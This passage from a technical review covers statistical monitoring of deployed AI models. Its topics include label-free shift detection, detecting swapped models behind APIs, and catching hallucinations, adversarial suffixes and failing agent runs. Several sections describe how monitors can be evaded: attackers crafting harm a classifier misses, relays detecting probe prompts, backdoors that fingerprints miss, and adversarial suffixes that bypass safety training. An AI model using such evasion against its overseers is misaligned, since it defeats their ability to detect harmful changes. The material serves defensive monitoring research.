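Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the labels with a second model that estimates the first model's error from its input. The estimates only need to separate large errors from small ones. Using labelled reference data, they choose one cut-off for the true error and another for the estimated error. The pair must catch as many large errors as possible, while at most 20% of the inputs it selects may be wrong selections. In deployment, the monitor counts how often the estimate exceeds its cut-off.

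Suppose the estimator selects 5% of the reference cases, and a fifth of these, or 1% of all cases, have small errors. If it later selects 9% of cases, the method subtracts the same 1% and infers that at least 8% have large errors. In practice it also allows for sampling error. The inference is valid only if wrong selections haven't become more common. If the extra 4% are unfamiliar but harmless prompts, the alarm is false.

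The method can also miss harm. If an update makes the model answer the same prompts less safely, an estimator that uses only the prompts selects as many of them as before. A designer can also give the estimator the responses, but it may still fail to recognize a new kind of harm.

Amoukou and colleagues compared their method with one that averages the estimated errors, using thousands of artificial shifts in four tabular datasets. For each method, they counted a shift as harmful if that method would detect it when given the true errors. Their method detected 83% of its harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The averaging method detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These figures can't rank the methods directly because the definition of a harmful shift differed between them.

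Their test on US census data is more informative because it used the same definition of harm for both methods. They trained each income classifier on one state's 2014 data and applied it to other states and later years. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false, while averaging detected 1% of the harmful shifts. So a label-free monitor can give trustworthy alarms on natural shifts, but this one missed about half of the harmful ones.

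### A few human labels and many automatic ones

An operator who can afford some human review can use it to correct the automatic judgments. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the risk in each period as

η × (average automatic loss on unreviewed responses) + average of (human loss − η × automatic loss) on reviewed responses.

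Suppose η = 1 and an automatic judge marks 6% of the unreviewed responses as harmful. Of the reviewed responses, it marks 7% as harmful and the human reviewers mark 3%. The judge therefore overestimates the harm rate by about four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6% − 4% = 2%. Zhang and colleagues put these estimates into a confidence sequence and use the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

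The estimate is correct on average however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the monitor sets η using only earlier data. But the human reviewers must see a random sample of the same traffic. Many safety teams send reviewers only flagged responses, and a correction based on those can't account for harmful responses the classifier missed. A team can review flagged responses more often if every response has a nonzero chance of being selected and the calculation weights each reviewed response by the inverse of its chance.

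The judge's accuracy determines how much the automatic labels help. At the best η, they multiply the variance of the estimate by

1 − ρ² × N/(N + n),

where ρ is the correlation between the automatic and human losses, N is the number of unreviewed responses and n is the number of reviewed ones. For example, the safety classifier in the label shift example flags 80% of harmful responses and 1.2% of harmless ones. If 2% of responses are harmful, ρ is about 0.67. With 15 unreviewed responses for each reviewed one, the variance falls by 42%, which is worth about 73% more human labels.

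If attackers then find harmful responses that the classifier doesn't recognize, ρ falls and most of this benefit disappears. The monitor becomes slower, but its estimate of the risk is still correct on average. A monitor that tracks only the flag rate could miss the attack entirely.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answering questions from several benchmarks. Each time step provided one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, they added questions that the model couldn't answer, and its running risk passed the allowed level at step 280. A monitor that used only the true labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and the combined monitor at about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and η adjusted over time, the alarm came at step 450 on average, compared with 509 for a much weaker judge.

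The improvement is modest, and the experiment allowed the monitor a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, more than most operators would accept. In a second experiment on images with increasing noise, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. A label-free monitor raised no alarm.

A tutorial for the software library glide, *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, simulates an assistant whose hallucination rate stays at 28% of conversations, below the alarm limit of 30%. Each week an automatic judge scores 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. Computing a fresh confidence interval every week produced false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. The combined monitor, with a confidence level of only 70%, raised none.

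The tutorial also simulates a gradual rise that begins after week 15, and the combined monitor detects it in week 38. Under the simulation's settings, the true weekly rate had been above 30% since week 18 and had reached about 55% by the alarm. Some of that delay comes from averaging over every week since launch. An operator who copies this design should restart the average regularly or open new tests over time, with a false-alarm budget that covers all of them.

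### Adapting to mild shifts with WATCH

*WATCH* (Weighted Adaptive Testing for Changepoint Hypotheses, 2025) adjusts the ranks in a conformal monitor for changes in the inputs. Its p-value weights each earlier score in proportion to how much more common that score's input has become, whereas an ordinary conformal p-value counts all earlier scores equally.

In the Portuguese example, each earlier Portuguese response gets a weight of 10%/5% = 2, and every other response gets 90%/95% = 0.95. Suppose Portuguese responses always have higher risk scores than the rest. Before the change, their p-values fill the top 5% of the range. Afterwards, 10% of unweighted p-values land there, so an ordinary conformal monitor that bets on high ranks collects evidence of a change. With the weights, earlier Portuguese responses take up the top 10% of the range, so the p-values are uniform again.

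The weights can't correct for every change. If an update makes the responses to the same prompts riskier, the inputs haven't changed, so the weights stay close to 1 and the new scores rank unusually high. If prompts arrive in a language that the reference data don't contain, there are no comparable earlier scores to weight more heavily. *WATCH* raises an alarm for both kinds of change and diagnoses which occurred. A second monitor that tracks only the inputs can help separate them. If that monitor hasn't raised an alarm, the likely cause is concept drift, and retraining on recent labels may help. If it has, the operator should first look for unfamiliar inputs.

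On real-world datasets, *WATCH* outperforms existing methods and detects harmful shifts faster than tracking standard risk metrics directly. Some of that speed probably comes from testing against a different baseline. A risk monitor with a margin needs evidence that the average loss has passed a ceiling, whereas a conformal monitor needs evidence only that the scores no longer fit the reweighted data.

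For the same reason, *WATCH* can't replace a risk ceiling. If traffic moves towards medical prompts, which get harmful responses three times as often as average, the weights can adjust for the shift, so *WATCH* may not raise an alarm even though total harm rises. The p-values are also uniform only if the weights are right, and the operator has to estimate the weights. *WATCH* seems most useful for deciding whether a model still behaves as expected on the inputs it receives. A separate risk monitor can check whether overall harm is acceptable.

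### Input changes as an early warning

The main objection to monitoring only harm is that a change in the inputs can be visible long before anyone can measure the harm it causes. Suppose reviewers label 200 responses a day and the harmful share rises to 4%, above a ceiling of 3%. At an ARL of 100,000 reviewed responses, detection takes about 7,400 reviews, or 37 days. If a shift in the prompts caused the rise, a monitor on all traffic could detect that shift within minutes or hours.

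*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) provides some support for this objection. The study added artificial drift to about 590,000 card transactions and withheld the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected the drift in every monitoring window when the inputs changed, whether or not their relation to fraud also changed, but never when only that relation changed. Fraudsters can exploit this gap by making new kinds of fraud look like ordinary transactions, and attackers who know what a safety monitor measures can exploit the same kind of gap.

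Detecting artificial drift doesn't show that an input alarm predicts harm. In the simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, conformal evidence looked much the same whether the drift was benign or harmful. The census results of Amoukou and colleagues are more encouraging, because their monitor used only inputs and few of its alarms were false. But their monitor included a model trained to predict errors, which a general test for input drift lacks.

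Input alarms are therefore a good reason to review more responses, but a weak reason to withdraw a model. If the alarm prompts the team to label 1,000 responses a day instead of 200, confirming a rise to 4% takes about a week instead of 37 days. The betting guarantee still holds, because the decision to label more depends only on past data and the new sample is still random. Dolin and colleagues suggest a similar order, testing performance after another test has found a change in the data. Some labelling is still needed before any input alarm, because a silent model update can leave the prompts unchanged.

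## Detecting a swapped or altered model behind an API

On 5 August 2025, a routing bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% two days later. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes this bug and two others that overlapped with it, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English responses. The first fixes went out in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared. Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the degradation users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

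A customer or outside auditor has even less information, because they see only the outputs. They want to know whether the model behind a stable name has been updated, fine-tuned, quantized (stored with fewer bits per weight to save money) or replaced with a cheaper one. Unlike the monitors described so far, they choose the prompts, and if they keep the prompts the same, a shift in traffic can't cause an alarm.

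### Testing one chosen behaviour

One approach is to compare the original and current models on a behaviour that matters, such as toxicity. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send each prompt to both models and score both responses from 0 to 1. The baseline is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most a tolerance ε, and the alternative is that it is larger.

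The test learns its bets as it goes. A small neural network φ trains on earlier scores to give higher values to the original model's scores than to the current model's. Each new pair of scores, b from the original and b′ from the current model, then multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

The distance is the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the factor averages at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds one. The wealth is therefore an e-process, so raising an alarm when it reaches 1/α keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most α.

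Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. With zero tolerance and α at 5%, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for versions further away. When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs, which is at most one false alarm per model because each had only 24 runs.

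With a tolerance of 0.0038, the distance that a change in sampling settings alone produces, the test still detected all five versions of Llama 3 that had been fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. All five had become more toxic, and one was more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less.

The distance doesn't distinguish improvement from deterioration, so improvements trigger alarms too. When Richter and colleagues replaced Llama 3 with a better translator, Aya-23-8B, the test raised an alarm in nearly every run after 100 samples. An operator who cares only about deterioration needs a one-sided bet, like the one against a risk ceiling.

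In these experiments the two models already differed at the first prompt, so the results don't show how long it takes to detect a later change. That delay could be long unless the monitor keeps opening new bets, because the tolerance reduces its wealth before the change. If the network places no bets, a tolerance of 0.0038 lowers the log wealth by 38 units over 10,000 prompts. The customer also has to save the original model's responses before that model becomes unavailable.

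### Tracking log probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these log probabilities to look for any change in the model. Its test sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output.

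The log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because servers process each request alongside other users' requests and on varying hardware. The method collects ten responses from each period and averages each token's log probability separately for each period. Its statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. A permutation test shuffles the responses between the periods many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The implied alternative is very broad because it includes any change that shifts these averages, but the test could miss a change that only made the log probabilities fluctuate more.

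Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small open models, made by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher statistic than an unchanged one. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, asking 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and Model Equality Testing, an earlier method that compares longer responses to 25 prompts, scored 0.670. Tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, was harder for every method to detect.

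At GPT-4.1 prices, the published annual costs are $0.14 for tracking, $146 for MET and $332 for the algebra questions. The token counts show that these figures cover one response per prompt per hour, so collecting ten new responses to each prompt takes ten hours. Running a complete test every hour would cost about ten times as much, or $1.40 a year for tracking.

The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (API addresses that each serve one model) every hour for more than four months. Their rule compared two adjacent windows of 24 responses and flagged a change when the difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is about one flag per 14 months of monitoring an endpoint, which would be tolerable even if every flag were false. How many flags were false and how many changes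 the rule missed are unknown. Two providers declined to share details, and two others didn't reply. The paper also doesn't report detection delay.

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter.

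### Why nearly tied tokens reveal small changes

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method that gets similar sensitivity from output tokens alone. B3IT relies on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among tokens. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest logit, or raw score, so most prompts give the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model. A border input is a prompt whose top two or more tokens are almost exactly tied, so repeated requests give different first tokens. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie.

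The paper's Fisher-information argument makes this precise. Fisher information measures how much one observation reveals about a small change in a parameter. If the weights move a small distance s in some direction, the power of the best possible test on n requests depends on s × √n × SNR, where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio. For a prompt with only two plausible tokens,

SNR² = g² × p(1 − p) / τ².

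Here g is how fast the gap between the two logits changes as the weights change, p is the probability of the first token, and τ is the temperature. When the two logits are equal, p(1 − p) is ¼ at any temperature, so SNR² grows without limit as τ approaches zero. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the division by τ², so SNR² falls to zero.

For small changes, the KL divergence is about half of s² × SNR², which can be substituted into the basic delay law, log(ARL)/KL. The table gives the resulting delay in requests for an update that changes the gap between two logits by 0.1, with an ARL of 10,000 requests.

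| Temperature | Tokens tied before the update | First token ahead by 1, then by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,400 | 9,100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 203,000 |
| 0.01 | 13 | practically never |

Exact ties are common, although they should have probability zero. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and random variation on the servers. At a temperature of exactly zero, that variation is the only source of randomness, so it presumably limits sensitivity in practice.

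To find border inputs, B3IT sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. This worked for 78% of 131 endpoints, all of them fairly cheap. Border inputs are easy to find for endpoints without reasoning, according to the conference abstract. Some reasoning endpoints hide the text that the method needs. Results can also differ between hosts of the same model. An earlier search found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API but none in about 15,000 requests on Amazon Bedrock.

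The theoretical version of the test raises an alarm if any token appears only in the reference responses or only in the new ones. The experiments used five border inputs, with 50 reference responses and three new ones for each. With only three new responses per input, the theoretical rule would raise a false alarm on 76% of checks, because three draws from a tied pair of tokens are all the same a quarter of the time and any one of the five inputs can trigger the alarm. The experiments instead averaged the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies) over the five inputs and compared that average with a threshold.

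On a larger set of altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The claim that it costs one-thirtieth as much is based on a comparison with MET at temperature zero, a variant Chauvin and colleagues created, which cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. This variant was the best black-box alternative they tested, but it never quite matched B3IT's accuracy. The claim doesn't cover log-probability tracking, which costs slightly less than B3IT when both run a complete test every hour.

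They also checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the host redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. This rule can't confirm a change in less than four days, and the paper gives neither its false-alarm rate nor its typical delay.

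### Comparing answers to a fixed set of prompts

Border inputs differ from model to model, so an operator may have to search for new ones after every change. Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, uses the same prompts for every endpoint. Each "fingerprint" takes 800 requests. The system represents the first token of each response as a vector and computes the energy distance between the old vectors X and the new vectors Y for each prompt:

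2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

X′ and Y′ are further independent draws from the old and new distributions. The distance compares the average gap between an old and a new response with the average gaps within each group. Under mild conditions it is zero only if the distributions match, so the alternative hypothesis covers any change in the distribution of the vectors that represent the first tokens. A permutation test on the distances summed over prompts gives a p-value, and the system uses e-values to combine these p-values over time. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

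Leshin and colleagues altered a locally hosted model in several ways, including quantizing it and replacing it with another. The system raised an alarm at the next hourly fingerprint for every change except a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect. It raised no false alarms. In commercial use, it raised an alarm for the provider Parasail, which confirmed that the cause was a switch of hardware after a server failed.

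Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audit relays, which resell access to other companies' models and could secretly serve cheaper ones. Their method prompts a model to pick from short lists of options such as letters, numbers or colours, because different models favour different options. An audit sends five prompts 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers per prompt. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each prompt, and a Cauchy combination test merges the five by averaging tan[π(½ − p)]. Very small p-values dominate this average. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.0001 and the others have 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005, so a clear difference on one prompt is enough to flag a relay.

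Miao and colleagues studied all 240 ways to substitute one of 16 current models for another. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct at a 5% significance level. An audit of these four cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

### Errors over months of checks

A 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable for a single audit, but an operator who repeats the audit every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year. The methods handle this problem very differently.

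| Method | Requests per check | Control of false alarms | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural shift auditing | batches of 100 prompts | caps the chance of ever raising one | often hundreds of prompts, if the change is there from the start |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 | fixed-sample test; improvised rule in the field | none |
| B3IT | 15 | fixed-sample test; improvised rule in the field | none |
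| Stability Monitor | 800 | accumulates evidence, but with no stated ARL | 1 fingerprint, or 18 for a small temperature change |
| Relay audit | 250 | fixed-sample test at 5% | none for continuous monitoring |

The fixed-sample tests are easy to convert into sequential ones. As in the conformal monitors, a betting function turns each p-value into an e-value. A simple choice is 1/(2√p), which gives an e-value of 50 when p is 0.0001 and about 16 when p is 0.001. For most substitutions in the relay study, the average p-value was between 0.0001 and 0.001. If a daily audit fed its e-values into an SR statistic with a threshold of 365, the monitor would average at most one false alarm a year and detect such a substitution in two or three days.

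An operator could apply a betting test directly to B3IT's tokens. Suppose each of five border inputs has two exactly tied tokens, and each of ten alternatives says that one input now always gives a particular one of its two. Under each alternative, three matching draws multiply the evidence by 8, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. Averaging the ten SR statistics would detect this change after six hourly checks, again with at most one false alarm a year. With daily checks, detection would take four days, which is no faster than the published rule can achieve, but the false-alarm rate would be known. Real ties are seldom exact, so the operator would have to estimate the token frequencies first. The log-probability study suggests trying CUSUM for that method too.

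These calculations assume that each p-value is valid given all the earlier ones, which isn't quite true when every check uses the same reference sample. If that sample is unusual, every comparison is biased in the same direction, and multiplying the evidence can cause a false alarm. This is a concern for Stability Monitor, which compares each fingerprint with the same baseline until it raises an alarm. Leshin and colleagues don't give the exact formula for combining the p-values, so it's hard to know how serious the problem is. A much larger reference sample reduces the problem, and behavioural shift auditing avoids it by using a fresh pair of responses for each prompt.

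### Broad fingerprints and narrow behaviour tests

Log probabilities and border inputs are best for detecting a small change that affects the whole model. B3IT detected even a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. But an alarm from either method gives little indication of whether the change matters. One change flagged in the log-probability study was probably just a superficial tokenizer update. The relay audit also often reacts to harmless settings. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but added instructions or changed its decoding settings, some of the mildest changes caused frequent rejections. All the large changes they tried on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, including a neutral persona, caused a rejection every time.

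A behaviour test can show whether a change matters if its score measures the harm and its tolerance matches what the operator would accept. It is also better than a fingerprint at finding a single altered behaviour, as long as the prompts trigger that behaviour. If a provider adds a filter that rewrites answers about elections, the model's response to "x" stays the same, and only prompts about elections can reveal the filter. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never activate. A fingerprint might detect the fine-tuning that installed a backdoor, but it wouldn't identify the backdoor.

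A narrow test can work well when the symptom is known, as with Anthropic's character bug. Suppose one English response in 100,000 normally contains stray Thai or Chinese characters, and a bug raises this to one in 1,000. At an ARL of 10,000 responses, the basic law gives a detection delay of about 2,500 responses, which would include two or three corrupted ones. After the incident, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

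The routing bug would have been harder to catch from outside because it affected so few requests at first. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a B3IT check of 15 requests would have had only an 11% chance of including a misrouted one. About two of a relay audit's 250 requests would have been misrouted, too few to shift the results noticeably. At the 16% peak, the number would have been about 40, and an audit could plausibly have detected the bug if the answers differed enough. Miao and colleagues also estimate what share of requests a substitute model handles. In their simulations where the substitute handled half the requests, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 250 requests and less than 2 points with 2,500.

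A dishonest provider can also recognize the probes. Single-letter prompts and repeated requests to pick a colour look nothing like ordinary traffic, so a relay could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. This is harder to do with a behaviour test, because its prompts can look like real use.

A product can get worse even when the model behind the API hasn't changed. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse, and Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and a new instruction to keep answers short. The API was unaffected, so a fingerprint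 of it would have shown no change. A fingerprint of Claude Code itself would have missed the deleted reasoning if it used only fresh sessions.

Anthropic's internal use and evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first either. The company later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that meant a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, a sequential monitor with an ARL of 10,000 tasks would need about 4,400 graded tasks to detect it. A customer who depends on the tool therefore has to test its behaviour through the product itself, on realistic long sessions, and needs thousands of them to detect a decline of this size.

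## Detecting a change within one response or agent run

Testing thousands of sessions can show that a product has declined, but it doesn't help the user whose session is going wrong now. A monitor that has to stop a single response or agent run can use only that response's few hundred tokens or that run's few dozen steps.

### A false-alarm budget for each run

Within a run, detection delay is counted in tokens or agent steps, and the run may end before the monitor raises an alarm. A short average delay is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the share of failures the monitor missed. Huang and Veeravalli instead use "latency", the number of observations within which the monitor detects a change with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

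The ARL is also a poor guide to how many runs a monitor will interrupt. A monitor with an ARL of 100 tokens has a false-alarm rate of 1% per token. If its false alarms were independent, it would interrupt about 70% of clean 120-token responses. To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need an ARL of about 12,000 tokens.

An SR statistic with a threshold of 12,000 provides this guarantee, because the chance of a false alarm in the first t observations is at most t divided by the threshold. In general, an alarm must require log(T/δ) units of evidence to keep the false-alarm probability within δ over a run of at most T observations. In this example that is 9.4 units, of which log(120), or 4.8, accounts for the change being able to start at any token. If the operator can't limit the run's length, the threshold has to rise during the run. Huang and Veeravalli's CUSUM threshold, with a 1% cap on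 the false-alarm probability and its tuning constant set to 2, reaches 14.7 by token 120.

An operator with plenty of clean past runs can usually set a lower threshold by recording the monitor's highest value in each run and picking a threshold that only 1% of the runs exceed. This accounts for dependence between tokens without modeling it, but future runs have to resemble the past ones.

### The onset of a hallucination

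Itkin applied change detection to RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked the passages that the source documents don't support. Itkin modeled each response as a two-state Markov chain. A faithful token has a 0.44% chance of being followed by a hallucinated one, and a hallucinated token has a 90.7% chance of being followed by another, so hallucinations last about 11 tokens on average. Letting the chain depend on more past tokens improved its log-likelihood by less than 0.35% for each token added.

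The detector receives 33 measurements per token, including the model's log probabilities and checks of whether the text follows from its source. Itkin estimates that these supply 3.5 units of evidence per hallucinated token. At an ARL of 100 tokens, which the study calls a false-alarm rate of 0.01, the basic delay law gives a lower bound on detection delay of log(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. A different estimate of the evidence raises the bound to 1.6 tokens.

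No practical detector comes close to this. The best one uses a recurrent neural network, which reads the tokens in order and estimates the probability p̂ that the current token is hallucinated. A CUSUM then adds up the network's log-odds:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(p̂ₜ/(1 − p̂ₜ)) − k).

The constant k is halfway between the average log-odds for faithful and for hallucinated tokens.

| Detector at an ARL of 100 tokens | Delay when it catches the onset | Onsets caught |
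|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, plain threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The learned CUSUM missed 76% of onsets. If each miss counts as a delay of all the remaining tokens, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens, depending on the detector. (The abstract puts every detector's catch rate below a third, but the nonlinear classifier's was 40%.)

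An alarm before the onset also counts as a miss, which probably explains why the learned CUSUM caught more onsets with a stricter false-alarm budget (32% at an ARL of 200, compared with 19% at an ARL of 50). Some detections must also be due to chance. The reported delays imply that roughly 75 tokens remain after a typical onset. An alarm that went off at random once per 100 tokens would fall within those 75 tokens about half the time, on average 30 to 40 tokens after the onset. The linear classifier's delay of 31 tokens is hardly better than that, but a delay of 11.5 tokens clearly is.

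Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from a better score for each token. Adding a CUSUM to the nonlinear classifier saved 4.5 tokens, and the recurrent network saved another 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

The learned score gains only 0.78 units of evidence per hallucinated token, so an average hallucination adds about 8.4 units before it ends. That is less than the 9.4-unit threshold needed to limit interruptions to 1% of clean responses. A monitor with an acceptable number of interruptions would therefore miss many hallucinations, even if it detected them as fast as the formula allows.

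### A sustained rise in the model's uncertainty

An adversarial suffix is text added to the end of a request to get around a model's safety training. Some suffixes are fluent enough that the whole prompt looks ordinary. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) look for the point in the prompt where the model's next-token predictions become less certain, as measured by entropy. Entropy is low when the model gives one token most of the probability and high when it spreads the probability over many tokens.

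The baseline comes from the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model. The monitor takes the median entropy over those instructions and a robust estimate of the spread, and expresses each user token's entropy as Z, the number of spreads above the median. It then runs a CUSUM:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k).

The alternative is a persistent upward shift of unspecified size, and k sets how far entropy must exceed the baseline before the statistic rises. The main experiments use k = 0. If the entropy of ordinary text averages the baseline value, this CUSUM has no downward drift before a change, and its peak grows with the square root of the prompt's length. A 400-token prompt would typically peak twice as high as a 100-token one, so a single threshold is more likely to flag long prompts. Setting k to −0.5 improved the results on all six models tested, but the statistic then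 climbs on ordinary text, so some of that improvement may come from measuring prompt length.

*TRACE* (2026), a detector of harmful responses, is similarly sensitive to length. It estimates a hazard q for each token and tracks the cumulative risk 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ), which can never fall. A constant hazard of 0.1% per token would bring the risk to 39% after 500 tokens.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested each model on 1,012 attack prompts with suffixes and 1,012 ordinary prompts, chosen so that average token probability alone couldn't separate them. The CUSUM's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, ranged from 0.77 to 0.85, and its AUC from 0.82 to 0.91. The best detector that averaged token log probabilities over fixed windows had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.83. On Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of the prompts that triggered the CUSUM were attacks with the alarm inside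 the suffix. For the fixed-window detectors, this share was between 17% and 46%.

The other 20.4% of triggered prompts were ordinary. Together with the F1 score of 0.82, this implies that the monitor caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of ordinary prompts. If 4% of the traffic were attacks, only about one alarm in seven would be genuine. The monitor is therefore more useful for deciding which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier than on its own. In a test on mostly harmless traffic, this avoided 34% to 42% of the classifier calls with about the same F1 score.

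On Llama 2 7B, accumulating scores across tokens with a CUSUM instead of judging each token separately raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 with entropy and from 0.73 to 0.87 with log probabilities. But entropy isn't a log-likelihood ratio and neighbouring tokens are dependent, so CUSUM's optimality results don't apply.

A CUSUM that looks for an upward shift in entropy can also miss loops in which the model confidently repeats itself, because entropy falls when the model is sure of the next token. It would do no better on these loops than a monitor that compared log probabilities with the model's own entropy, which detected only 42% of such streams in an artificial test in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026). That monitor also raised false alarms on 63% of healthy streams.

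### Predicting whether an agent run will succeed

A verifier is a model that scores an agent's work after every step, usually with an estimated probability of success. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns these scores into a sequential test. The baseline hypothesis is that the scores follow their distribution in successful runs, and the alternative is that they follow their distribution in failed runs. The test has no change point because it assumes each run belongs to one group or the other from the first step.

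The statistic is the likelihood ratio of the whole score history up to step t:

Mₜ = p(scores up to t | failure) / p(scores up to t | success).

E-valuator estimates this ratio by training a separate classifier for each step on past runs, so the alternative can account for when scores occur and in what order. For example, if successful runs often recover from a low score at step 2, that score is weak evidence of failure, but the same score at step 8 may be strong evidence.

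When the ratio is estimated, the usual threshold of 1/α may not keep the false-alarm rate below α, so E-valuator sets its threshold from the highest ratio in each of a set of successful runs. The threshold is high enough that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share α of future successful runs will exceed it. This requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs, which is 59 for a 5% false-alarm rate at 95% confidence and 299 for a 1% rate at the same confidence.

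Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six mathematics and question-answering datasets. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of failed runs and interrupted 31% of successful ones. A single threshold on the verifier's raw score, calibrated in the same way, caught 36% and interrupted 12%. E-valuator made better use of the allowed false alarms, but it also raised more of them, so the gap of 42 percentage points in failed runs caught overstates its advantage.

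Few operators could accept interrupting 31% of successful runs. On MATH, a set of competition problems, stopping runs early saved 16% of the tokens but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%, a loss of about one correct answer in seven. The simpler methods saved less than 2% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

### A camera that loses its target

Object tracking is a similar problem with much longer runs. A tracker follows an object from one video frame to the next and may switch to the wrong object when something blocks the view. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) uses the same kind of bet as the risk monitor of Timans and colleagues, but on tracking quality M instead of loss. Each frame multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(ε − M), where ε is the lowest acceptable expected quality. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches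 10, which keeps the false-alarm probability to at most 10% per video.

The study tested two trackers on 50 videos from each of four collections. False alarms stayed within the 10% limit. Average delays were 21 to 57 frames (roughly one to three seconds) on three collections. On LaSOT, where objects tend to move more slowly and quality falls more gradually, they were 102 to 178 frames (three to six seconds). These delays exclude missed failures and depend on the study's definition of failure, which requires quality to stay below ε for two seconds.

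The main results also measure quality using the object's true position, which isn't available in deployment. One alternative is the tracker's confidence, but in one example it stayed high after the tracker had drifted off its target, and the monitor never raised an alarm.

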